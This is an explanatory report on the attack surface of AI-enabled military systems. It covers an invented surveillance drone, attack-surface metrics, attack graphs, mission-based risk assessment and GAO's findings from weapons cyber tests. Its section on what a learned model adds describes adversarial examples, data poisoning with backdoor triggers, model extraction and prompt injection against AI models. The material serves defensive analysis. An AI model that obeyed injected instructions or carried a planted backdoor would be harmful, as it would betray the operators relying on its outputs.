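# The attack surface of AI-enabled military systems

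## What an attack surface is and what AI adds to it

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of places where an attacker can try to send in data or commands, extract data, or alter part of the system. Security engineers use the term for office networks, cars and power stations. It now applies to weapons too, because aircraft, ships and drones run on software and exchange data with other machines. A growing number of them also carry artificial intelligence (AI) that recognises objects in images or advises commanders.

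The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as every point on the boundary of a system, or of its environment, where someone can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, uses a narrower definition in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that mentions only entering and extracting data. The difference matters for AI because a person who paints a pattern on a roof to confuse a drone's camera affects the drone without entering it.

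An entry point is one place on the attack surface, such as a login, a radio link, a maintenance port or a camera. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes an entry point usable to an attacker, and an entry point can exist without a known flaw. Attacker access means what a particular attacker can already reach. One attacker may be able to stand under a flight path with a transmitter, while another who works for a supplier can alter a component before delivery. The consequence is what happens to the mission, or to people, if the attack works. GAO treats risk as a function of the attacker's intent and capabilities, the vulnerabilities and the consequences, so a long list of entry points does not by itself mean a high risk.

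A 2015 demonstration on a Jeep Cherokee shows why these terms need to be kept distinct. Researchers took remote control of the car, shut off its engine and operated its brakes. According to GAO, they first reached a component with an Internet connection, and from there the internal network that links the units controlling the car's main functions. The connected component was the entry point, and its flaws were the vulnerability. The researchers' access began as an Internet connection and grew to include the internal network. The consequence was that the driver could not fully control the car. If the component had had no path to the brakes, the same flaw at the same entry point would have been a nuisance.

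### An invented surveillance drone

The relevant details of real military drones are secret, so the example here is an invented one. It films roads and buildings, picks out vehicles with an image-recognition model, and sends video and position reports to an operator. A model is the trained part of an AI system, whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules a programmer wrote. The drone and its support equipment have nine parts.

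| Part | What it takes in | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | Image-recognition model, operator |
| Navigation receiver | Satellite signals | Flight computer |
| Flight computer | Sensor readings, mission plan, commands | Motors and control surfaces |
| Image-recognition model | Camera frames | Operator; flight computer, when the drone follows a vehicle |
| Radio link | Any transmission in range on its frequencies | Flight computer, ground station |
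| Ground station | Video, position reports, the operator's input | Operator, flight computer |
| Maintenance laptop | Files from the update server and from memory sticks | Flight computer |
| Update server | New software and new versions of the model | Maintenance laptop, ground station |
| Training-data store | Labelled images from past flights and outside suppliers | The next version of the model |

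Much of the published evidence on such parts comes from civil aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on drones under 55 pounds, subsystem by subsystem. These drones are easier to attack than military ones. Many send unencrypted video, and they lack interference-rejecting antennas, which are too heavy and expensive for them. The survey is therefore a better guide to where a military drone's entry points are than to how easily an attacker could exploit them.

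The outermost layer is the physical world. An attacker can use a printed patch, a projected light or a shadow to change what the drone's camera captures without touching the drone. The attacker can also jam the satellite signals with a modest transmitter, because those signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground.

Hardware is also part of the attack surface. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone can try to extract its cryptographic keys, and a dishonest chip supplier can build in a hidden function before the drone is built. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from the US national laboratory Sandia, cites an attack that copies an entire neural network from the unencrypted traffic between a graphics processor and the rest of its computer. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an enemy gains by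 capturing a drone.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. On the drone it sits in the flight computer, and the usual way to reach it is through maintenance. *SoK*, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's 2026 review of 1,899 studies of unmanned vehicles, cites documented cases in which compromised maintenance laptops or counterfeit USB adapters could install hidden access in flight controllers. Crews tend to trust these connections. The same cable often carries the mission plan, with its waypoints, no-go boundaries and camera schedule, so an attacker could also use a weakness in maintenance to redirect the flight.

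Ordinary software runs above the firmware, including operating systems, map displays, video players and the tools that build the model. Many weapons use commercial and open-source code and, as GAO notes, inherit its flaws. The same is true of AI tools. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Installation software fetched this package instead of the real one, and the package sent usernames and private files to the attacker. Smith and Ingram count this as a threat to AI, though the attack did not depend on how a model learns.

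The model is a file of numbers plus the software that runs it. Whoever can change the file can change what the drone recognises. Some file formats can also carry executable code. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, and Smith and Ingram report that such uploads were still appearing a year later. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a fault that compression activates.

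The data layer includes the training images, the maps and the mission plan. Theft alone can do damage, because an enemy with the training images can work out what the model has never seen. The network layer includes the radio link and everything behind the ground station. MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use to exchange commands and position reports, sends messages in plain text. Its newer version can sign messages to prove their origin, but Sharifi and colleagues found that few operators use this option.

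People are the last layer. Operators choose passwords, mechanics plug in memory sticks, and contractors label training images. An operator watching a falsified video feed has no reason to intervene.

### How a foothold spreads

Each part of the drone acts on data from other parts, often without checking it. Engineers call this a trust relationship. *An Architectural Perspective on Securing Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a 2024 slide presentation by McClurg and Vriesenga from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, describes attacks that move along these relationships from the whole platform down through its network, replaceable units and circuit boards to a chip. The effects then travel back up. McClurg and Vriesenga also assert that most connections between components in modern systems are unsecured. They give no count, so the claim is supported only by BAE's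 engineering experience from applying this method of analysis to its own products.

Suppose an attacker infects the example drone's maintenance laptop. The flight computer accepts files from the laptop, so the attacker can change the mission plan. The ground station accepts position reports from the drone, so altered software on board can report the planned route while the aircraft flies another. If the update server also accepts uploads from the laptop, the attacker may reach the whole fleet.

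In a similar attack in 2013, hackers entered the retailer Target's network through a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor. They reached the payment system, which had no direct Internet connection but shared a network with less sensitive equipment, and took data on 41 million customers. GAO used the case to illustrate a worry that many defence officials had raised about weapons sharing networks with less protected systems.

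Designers try to break such chains by comparing sources, such as checking satellite position against the drone's motion sensors. The comparison fails if an attacker falsifies both so that they still agree. Backup links can also add risk. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe a "redundancy paradox", in which a second link meant for resilience gives an attacker the chance to push the vehicle off its strong link and onto a weaker one.

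Effects also cross between the digital and the physical. A changed number in a mission plan can send an aircraft over the wrong valley. In the other direction, Sharifi and colleagues cite experiments in which sound at the right pitch made tiny motion sensors register accelerations that had not occurred. A flight computer that accepts such readings will move the aircraft to correct for them.

### What a learned model adds

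Adding an AI model to a drone removes none of the drone's existing attack surface. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, starts with that existing surface and then describes what the model adds.

Among other things, AI adds the physical scene that a system's sensors observe to its attack surface. Conventional software also reads sensors, but a programmer decides how it responds to each reading, whereas a model's response comes from patterns in its training examples and nobody specified it. An enemy can therefore cause a wrong answer by rearranging the scene, without getting past a login or firewall.

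The training data and the model file also become targets, and an attacker can reach them months before the drone flies. Retraining prolongs the exposure, because if mission footage goes back into the training data, an enemy who controls what the drone films can influence what the next model learns. The National Academies call this an inherent trade-off, since the same footage keeps the model up to date.

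Faults are also harder to find in a model than in ordinary code. A reviewer can check the drone's altitude limit by reading the line of code that sets it. The model recognises a truck using a very large set of numbers whose joint effect appears only when it runs, so testers must try inputs and watch the results. They cannot try every input. The National Academies judge it intractable to test for every hidden trigger that an attacker might have planted, and recommend monitoring for failing performance in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that the learning algorithms in common use lack formal security proofs comparable to those on which modern cryptography often rests. Most defences are in use because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

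Four kinds of attack on models recur in the literature:

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misreads it, such as a truck under a patterned sheet that the drone's model labels a shed.
- Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the model later misbehaves. In the backdoor variety, the model works normally until a chosen pattern appears.
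- Model theft, or model extraction, recovers a model's design or its learned numbers, for example by sending it many inputs and recording the answers.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model then follows them. The drone's image-recognition model is not open to this, but a ground station that used a language model to summarise intercepted messages would be.

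These attacks require different kinds of access. An adversarial example requires control over what the camera sees, while poisoning requires a way into the training data. A backdoor generally requires both, because the attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later show it to the drone. Stealing the model by questioning it requires running it many times, which an enemy normally couldn't do until it obtained a drone.

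Sources disagree about how much these attacks add to the danger. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini (2024) argues that AI makes military systems vulnerable in ways that traditional platforms are not. Her hypothetical examples include doctored drone imagery that hides a mobile missile launcher and poisoned data that makes friendly forces look hostile. The National Academies accept that these new routes of attack exist but find that ordinary threats, such as software flaws and insiders, frequently dominate. They also think that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. Smith and Ingram add that an attacker who has already broken into a system seldom needs to craft adversarial examples, because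 tampering with the AI component directly is often easier.

The second view is stronger when attackers must break in. But the National Academies acknowledge that it has a gap, because attackers can manipulate the scene without breaking in, and an attack developed on a public model sometimes works on a secret one.

### Cyber-attack, jamming and deception

A cyber-attack feeds a system's software data or commands that make it do what the attacker wants. Jamming transmits interference so that a receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Deception supplies a false signal or scene that a working system accepts as true. These attacks need different remedies because encryption and proof of identity stop forged commands but not jamming, and a software patch cannot remove a physical deception such as paint on a roof.

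The categories overlap. Sharifi and colleagues include among jammers a "deceptive" type that imitates valid messages, and they list takeover attempts among its results, which makes it a cyber-attack by radio. Spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals, deceives the receiver and also puts data the attacker has chosen into the navigation software. Even plain noise can affect software, because when a drone loses its radio link, its autopilot may switch to a programmed response such as hovering, landing or flying home. An adversarial example is also a form of deception, similar to camouflage but designed to exploit a model's errors instead of fooling a human eye.

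### Three sources of growth

The attack surface of military AI grows in three ways. One is through the combination of physical parts with software. Each sensor gives attackers another way in, and an attack can have physical effects through any motor or weapon the system controls. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), regards any exchange of information as a potential access point. According to GAO, an attacker may reach even a system with no Internet connection through a USB device or a compact disc.

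Partner nations also add to the attack surface. If a second country buys the example drone, it brings its own ground stations, repair depots and user accounts, and perhaps its own images for the training-data store. If its rules for maintenance laptops are looser and the two countries use the same update server, the first country's fleet is exposed to the same risk.

The last is connectivity. Weapons connect to military networks, which sometimes connect to contractors' networks, and a weapon with no Internet link of its own may depend on an electrical system that has one. Each link exposes a system to whatever can reach the other end, though GAO acknowledges that these links also improve command and knowledge of the battlefield. If a commander watches a drone's video on a tablet at headquarters, the tablet becomes part of the drone's attack surface.

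## How an attack surface is measured

There is no absolute scale for the security of a computer system. A count of known bugs leaves out the undiscovered ones, and a count of published security warnings does not reflect how a particular machine is set up. In the early 2000s, engineers at Microsoft tried instead to count the features of a system that attackers tend to use.

Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, urged developers to install only the features a product needs, so that less code would be open to attack. He picked 17 kinds of feature in Windows, gave each a weight and added up a score. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, added three more kinds and formalized the idea.

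The researchers' 20 features included open network connections, administrator accounts and files that anyone could change. Each background service added 0.4 to the score, plus 0.8 if it started by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. A Windows NT 4.0 machine with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 in its default state and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. The Code Red worm did not affect machines in that stricter configuration, which is consistent with the lower score but does not prove that the weights are right.

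Howard and colleagues warned against reading too much into the total score, because it adds together unlike things. A machine with many open connections and no guest accounts could score the same as one with no open connections and many guest accounts, though the two are exposed to different attacks. They also thought it a big mistake to use the score to compare Windows with Linux. It is useful only for comparing versions of the same system in the same environment.

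### Manadhata and Wing's metric

The Windows list came from the history of attacks on Windows, so it was of little help with a system that had no such history. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University removed that dependence in "An Attack Surface Metric", which first appeared as a technical report in 2005. They start from what an attacker must do, which is to send data into the system or get data out, and count three kinds of resource that make this possible:

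- Methods are the routines in a program's code that receive data from outside or send it out.
- Channels are the connections that carry the data, such as network sockets.
- Untrusted data items are stored items, mostly files, that the system uses and an attacker may also be able to read or write.

Each resource has a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges with which the code runs. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The attack surface is then three sums, which Manadhata and Wing keep apart:

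weight = damage potential ÷ effort

attack surface = (sum of method weights, sum of channel weights, sum of data-item weights)

Analysing the source code identifies the methods, and watching the program run identifies the channels and files. Watching can miss a connection that the program rarely opens, so the measured attack surface may be too small.

Manadhata and Wing tried the metric on two free FTP servers, programs that let people fetch and store files over a network. They gave code a damage value of 5 if it ran as root, the administrator account on Unix computers, and 3 if it ran with an ordinary user's privileges. They scored the effort of gaining access as 5 for root, 3 for an ordinary login and 1 for no login. A root routine that anyone could reach without logging in therefore scored 5 ÷ 1 = 5, while an ordinary routine behind a login scored 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

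| | ProFTPD 1.2.10 | Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 312.99 | 392.33 |
| Channels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data items | 18.90 | 17.60 |

Wu-FTPD scored worse on methods largely because it had more code running as root that people could reach without logging in. That code accounts for 195 of its 392 points. The ProFTPD figure seems to be wrong, since the published counts add up to 322, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.

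The order was reversed for data items. Wu-FTPD used slightly more files, but ProFTPD left more of them open to every user, so a plain file count would have given the opposite ranking from the metric. Manadhata and Wing do not name an overall winner. ProFTPD is the better choice for someone worried about attackers gaining administrator rights, and Wu-FTPD for someone worried about stored files.

To validate the metric, Manadhata and Wing predicted that the server with the higher method score would also have more reported vulnerabilities. The prediction held. Wu-FTPD, which had the higher score, had one report to ProFTPD's none in the advisories of CERT, a security response centre; four to two in the MITRE database; and seven to three in the SecurityFocus database. This is thin evidence because it covers only two programs and a handful of reports, some of which may describe the same flaw, and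 it tests only the method score. Manadhata and Wing called the validation partial.

They also checked how far the results depended on their choice of weights. Doubling all the values, doubling the largest or halving the smallest left the ranking unchanged. In a wider test, the ranking changed when they put very large gaps between the privilege levels and moderate ones between the access levels, and ProFTPD came out worse on methods, by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. In a comparison of two mail servers with 239 and 147 entry and exit points, almost no choice of weights changed the order. The metric is therefore fairly dependable when one system exposes much more code than another, and much less so when the two are close.

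### The metric applied to the drone

The invented surveillance drone illustrates how the metric works when a system grows. The weights are also invented. At the start, the drone has three routines that accept outside data: one handles radio commands, one imports files from the maintenance laptop, and one reads position reports at the ground station. It has one channel, the radio link, and one data item, the stored camera image. Each routine, channel and data item has a weight of 1, so the attack surface is (3, 1, 1).

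A partner nation then connects through a gateway, a computer that passes data between the two countries' networks. The gateway's software can rewrite mission plans, so its damage value is 4. Any partner user with a login can reach it, which sets the effort at 2 and makes its method weight 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The connection also adds a channel with a weight of 1, and three shared files add 1 each to the data score.

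Next the manufacturer adds remote updates for the image-recognition model. The update routine can replace the whole model, so its damage value is 5, but an attacker would need an engineer's credentials to use it, so its effort value is 4. This adds 5/4, or 1.25, to the total for methods. The updates travel over a link that is already counted and create no new shared file.

| | Methods | Channels | Data items |
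|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Partner gateway | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Remote model updates | +1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Enlarged system** | **6.25** | **2** | **4** |
| Cut in the gateway's privileges | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **After the cut** | **4.75** | **2** | **4** |

In the last step, engineers remove the gateway's ability to rewrite mission plans. Its damage value falls from 4 to 1 and its weight from 2 to 0.5. The other two scores stay the same because the connection and the shared files remain. A comparison like this helps a design team see which change reduces exposure and what exposure is left.

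The scores do not measure how likely an attack is, because they do not account for who might attack or whether any of the routines contains a flaw. A method score of 6.25 therefore does not mean that an attack is about twice as likely as with a score of 3. The weights also depend on the assessor's judgement. An assessor who thought partner logins were as hard to steal as an engineer's credentials would set the effort at 4, which would halve the gateway's weight even though the system had not changed.

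The metric also does not model chains of attack, because it adds up the exposed routines on each machine separately. For example, it does not account for an attack that spreads from an infected maintenance laptop through the update server to the whole fleet.

### Why a model strains the method

In the example, the camera image counts as one data item. Many image-recognition models take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 150,528 values (224 × 224 × 3), each of which an attacker might alter.

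Counting every pixel value as a separate item with a weight of 1 would raise the drone's data score from 4 to 150,531 and make the shared files' contribution negligible. The larger score would also be misleading, because someone with a painted sheet cannot set pixels one at a time, and the combination of values is what fools a model. Neither way of counting would reflect the improvement if engineers retrained the model to resist painted patterns.

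The damage values are also a problem. Manadhata and Wing infer a method's damage potential from its privileges, but an image-recognition model may have no power to delete files or open connections and still influence where the drone flies. Smith and Ingram point out that people who attack AI may want to slow the model down, flood its users with false alarms or make it less accurate, rather than gain higher privileges. An assessor could base the damage value on such consequences instead, but would then have to know what the drone is for.

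### Attack graphs

Analysts use attack graphs to study the chains that the metric leaves out. Each point in the graph is a position an attacker could hold, and each arrow is a possible step, labeled with what it requires, such as a password or a known flaw. Software can search the graph for routes from the attacker's starting access to a goal.

Suppose the attacker's goal is to put a false mission plan on the drone's flight computer. Three routes might lead there:

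- An infected memory stick gives access to the maintenance laptop, which sends files to the flight computer.
- A stolen supplier account gives access to the update server, then to the laptop and the flight computer.
- A stolen partner login gives access to the gateway, then to the ground station and the flight computer.

If the flight computer accepts only mission plans with a valid digital signature, and the signing key is not on the laptop, neither route through the laptop works. The route through the gateway may still work if the ground station signs any plan it receives from the gateway. The graph shows the designers where one change blocks several attacks and where they need a further change.

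McClurg and Vriesenga propose a similar analysis at BAE Systems, in which engineers look for inappropriate trust relationships and match a defence to each. Two devices might have to prove their identity to each other, or a "guard" might compare new sensor data with past data before the model receives it.

Some analysts also try to assign probabilities to the steps. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (2025), an article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, covers attack trees, related diagrams that start from the attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. If a route has three independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole route succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. But if one stolen password opens both of the first two machines, those steps succeed or fail together, and the route succeeds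 25% of the time. Analysts seldom have good data on the probability of each step or on how the steps depend on each other.

An attack graph can include only the connections and flaws that its makers know about or are willing to assume, and graphs of large networks are hard to build and read. Attacks on AI models are harder to graph than steps like using a stolen password, which either works or doesn't. A painted roof may cause a model to mislabel a building from one height and angle but not from another, and a single arrow from "painted roof" to "wrong label" doesn't show that uncertainty.

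### Inventories and threat catalogues

Analysts can only diagram the components they know about. A software bill of materials helps by listing the packages in a product, with their versions and suppliers. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, the owner of a fleet can search the list to see which vehicles contain it. An equivalent inventory for AI also lists the models, their training data, and where both came from.

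These lists can be very long. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together could collect data, train a model and run it. The projects depend directly on 4,664 outside packages, which in turn depend on others, for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. A small drone would carry only a fraction of this code, but the computers that build and update its model could depend on much of it.

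An inventory is most useful after someone has found a problem. In early 2026 attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, with a hidden function that stole cloud passwords and other secrets. An organisation with an up-to-date inventory could check whether it had installed that release, but the inventory would not have marked it as malicious beforehand.

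The inventory of a model also cannot confirm how the model was trained. Smith and Ingram recommend using cryptographic checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file, to confirm that a downloaded model is authentic. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a matching fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the file since its publisher computed the fingerprint, but not that the publisher trained the model as described. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare the results. This check fails for models because training one twice generally produces two different files.

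Inventories also don't usually record how one part depends on another's behaviour. A prompt written for one language model may stop working properly with its successor. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change it without changing the name on the customer's list. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% within three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

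Threat catalogues list attacks instead of components. The best-known one for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system, gaining access to the model or stealing data. It also includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations.

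An assessor can go through ATLAS and check whether each technique would work against the drone. For example, an outsider might be able to get false images into the training-data store, or someone with a captured drone might be able to query the model until they had copied it. This is a good way to catch attacks that conventional security specialists might not think of. But ATLAS does not cover how likely an attack on a given drone is or how it would affect a mission, and new attacks are added only after someone has discovered and reported them.

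### Mission-based cyber risk assessment

A mission-based cyber risk assessment starts from what a military unit has to accomplish and works back to the attacks that could prevent it. Pentagon policy requires these assessments and expects programmes to repeat them as a system changes. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists five activities that feed into one: reviewing the security requirements, studying current threats, describing the attack surface, identifying the critical parts and using earlier test results. (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, hence the office's name.)

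Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, a slide presentation by a Pentagon testing official, illustrates the work with an imaginary system for managing emergency vehicles. It consists of a central service in the cloud, a gateway that handles each vehicle's communications and a terminal for the user. The assessment can be set out in six steps:

1. The team names the missions. Here they are to provide communications, manage the vehicle fleet and manage the emergency response.
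2. It identifies the parts and data on which each mission depends, such as the vehicles' locations and the system's software updates.
3. It lists each way into the system, the first vulnerable component on that path and the controls that protect it, and rates from 1 to 5 how feasible an attack would be.
4. It rates the threat from 1 to 5, using intelligence about what opponents know how to do.
5. It traces what a successful attack would do to each mission, and ranks the risks by likelihood and impact.
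6. Engineers fix the worst problems, testers check the fixes, and the team updates the assessment.

Standard's ratings for the ways into the imaginary system show what the third and fourth steps produce.

| Way in | Feasibility | Threat | Reason for the feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's internal network, to the gateway | 4 | 5 | The network cannot check who sent a message, but an attacker needs physical access or advanced remote techniques |
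| USB port, to the terminal | 1 | 4 | Technicians have disabled the ports and filled them with epoxy |
| Gateway supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have carried out successful supply-chain attacks |
| Terminal supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have carried out successful supply-chain attacks |

In one sample finding, an attacker cuts off the navigation data that the gateway sends to the terminal. Dispatchers then cannot see where the vehicles are, which damages the fleet-management mission, so Standard rates the impact as high. Unlike the attack surface metric or an inventory, the finding connects a technical fault to an effect that matters to a commander.

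The same reasoning could change priorities for the surveillance drone. An hour's loss of the radio link may be tolerable if the drone is mapping roads, because it can store the images and deliver them after landing. The same loss could be fatal if the drone is guiding troops away from an enemy column, yet the metric gives the link the same weight in both cases.

The method's weak point is that it depends on what the team knows and assumes. The results will not include an attack on a mission that nobody listed. The USB port's rating of 1 holds only while the epoxy is in place on every terminal, including those returned from repair. The 1-to-5 ratings are expert opinions, though a grid of numbers can make them look like measurements.

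### Cyber tabletops

One way to carry out such an assessment is a cyber tabletop, a wargame played through discussion. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), it costs less than other methods of mission-based assessment. An operational team has a realistic mission to complete, an opposing team plans cyber-attacks to stop it, and a leadership team runs the exercise.

The guide divides the work into preparation, the exercise, analysis and reporting. During preparation, the teams collect documents about the system, and the opposing team uses them to look for ways in. *Cyber Table Top Facilitator*, a course in the training catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, teaches a "wheel of access" for drawing the attack surface at this stage. After the exercise, three working meetings cover the proposed attacks, their effects on the mission, their likelihood and possible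 remedies. The participants plot the resulting risks on a five-by-five grid.

Tabletops are useful for uncovering knowledge that is not in the design documents. Suppose the opposing team proposes to make the drone's model label trucks as sheds. The operators might reply that they check every image by eye, so the attack would achieve little. Or they might admit that on a busy night they look only at the vehicles the model has marked. The second answer would show that the attack is much more serious, and a software scan would not have revealed how the operators work.

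A tabletop exercise doesn't prove that an attack works, because nobody touches the system. Proving that takes a technical test, such as one by a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. The Department of War notes that the tabletop process contains no steps for describing the attack surface, identifying critical parts or assessing the threat, so the planners have to do this work separately with the system's engineers. If their description leaves out the training-data store, the opposing team may never think of attacking it.

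This is a particular danger with AI, because often no one group of specialists is responsible for it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its research partners, gives a hypothetical example. A team of security testers checks a robot for familiar software flaws but does not try altered images. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider what happens if the model misreads a scene. The robot passes both reviews, but an adversarial example could still make it move dangerously.

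Kapusta and colleagues want programmes to combine the evidence from such reviews into a single argument that the system is acceptably safe and effective, and to add tests of attacks on the model where needed. Official testing guidance was still incomplete in 2025. The Pentagon published a new guidebook on cyber testing in June, and Standard's slides, dated 31 July, listed its appendix on AI as a separate online document due in August. SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to develop red teams that can test AI under battlefield conditions.

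## What testers found in US weapon systems

The Pentagon has tested its weapons' cybersecurity for years and keeps most of the results secret. The fullest public account is still GAO's 2018 audit of weapons under development. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapon programmes.

GAO's auditors read reports of cyber tests that military teams had carried out between 2012 and 2017. The tests covered selected weapons, including aircraft, ships and communication systems, with at least one programme from each service. The auditors also interviewed officials from nine programme offices, but ran no tests themselves. GAO withheld the names of the weapons and the offices.

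Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an attacker could use to stop a mission. Operational tests take place late in development, under realistic conditions. Each individual example comes from a single weapon, and GAO cautions against applying it to all the others.

Testers broke into US weapon systems mostly through ordinary weaknesses. In one test, two people gained initial access in an hour and full control in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. One team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue, and another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

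| What testers did | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds | A weak password |
| Looked up administrator passwords on the Internet | Nobody had changed the defaults in commercial or open-source software |
| Read an administrator's login details from an ordinary user's account | The weapon's internal messages were unencrypted |
| Took control through flaws that an earlier test had found | The programme had fixed only 1 of 20 |

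Officials from the programme in the last row said they had worked out a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another weapon, testers exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

Some weapons partly shut down when testers merely scanned them, which is a basic technique for probing a system to see what is there. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons. Most attackers would start with a scan, so these weapons might have failed before the attack itself began.

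Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice despite being deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

Some programmes did better. One weapon kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could get near it, such as visitors touring a ship.

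### Why officials doubted the findings

Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never had a cyber test, told GAO that their weapons were secure because of the security controls they had installed. The weapon with unencrypted internal messages had a control that limited each user to the functions needed for the job, but the testers got around it by reading an administrator's password in those messages.

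Officials whose weapons had been tested objected that the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, and even asked the programme office for design details. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real adversary doesn't face a tester's limits on time and money. This extra help makes up for some of that difference. That is a good answer if the adversary is a capable state, but a test with inside information is weaker evidence of what a small group of hackers could do.

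Other features of the tests made the weapons look safer than they were. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it, and another could not attack through classified networks. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and did not cover counterfeit parts. Testers also looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find them all. GAO reasonably concluded that the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total, though nobody can measure that fraction.

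A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password or enter a system is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years trying. The findings also describe the systems at particular dates, and programmes may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

### Software, connections and neglect

GAO's explanation starts with the growth of the attack surface. Computers now run nearly every function of a weapon, from the pilot's oxygen supply to the interception of missiles. The armed forces wanted this, and the Navy, for example, has tried for decades to automate shipboard work so that ships need smaller crews. But every added computer and connection gave attackers another way in. GAO pointed out that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers, although several officials thought their weapons were safer than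 other systems because they typically had no direct Internet connection.

GAO also blamed the Pentagon's priorities. Official bodies had warned about the risks of networked software since at least 1991, but until about 2014 the Pentagon concentrated on protecting office networks and traditional computer systems. Its main policy on weapon requirements did not require programmes to list cyber-attack among the main threats a weapon had to survive. Some programme offices then tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that they had no cyber requirements to meet. GAO thought the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to security. These weapons also endanger newer ones that connect to or depend on them.

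Fixing such weapons is slow. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing an update could take months. Testing matters because a faulty update to an aircraft could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons must return to specific locations to be updated.

The test results fit GAO's explanation but don't show how much each cause contributed. GAO did not compare heavily connected weapons with isolated ones. Connections could let an attacker reach a login screen, but the password that took nine seconds to guess was a separate weakness. Much of the exposure came from poor maintenance and management, which the Pentagon could have improved without disconnecting anything. None of GAO's examples involves an attack on a learned model.

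### What the contracts left out

GAO returned to the subject in 2021 and found some progress. The programmes it examined had carried out or planned more cyber tests during development than earlier programmes had. But three of five programmes had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors are responsible only for what a contract specifies, and the Pentagon's own guidance was not to expect anything more.

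Some contracts gained security requirements later, but these requirements were vague. GAO wanted contracts to state what security a weapon needed, how the government would check it and when it could reject the work. Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such contracts, so GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps produce their own. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish the guidance for the Navy and Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO's recommendation.

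### Harder to enter, still weak inside

DOT&E runs a programme of cyber assessments that complements the tests of individual weapons. Congress set it up in fiscal 2003. Red teams attack military commands, mostly during large exercises, so the results show how well people and networks cope together.

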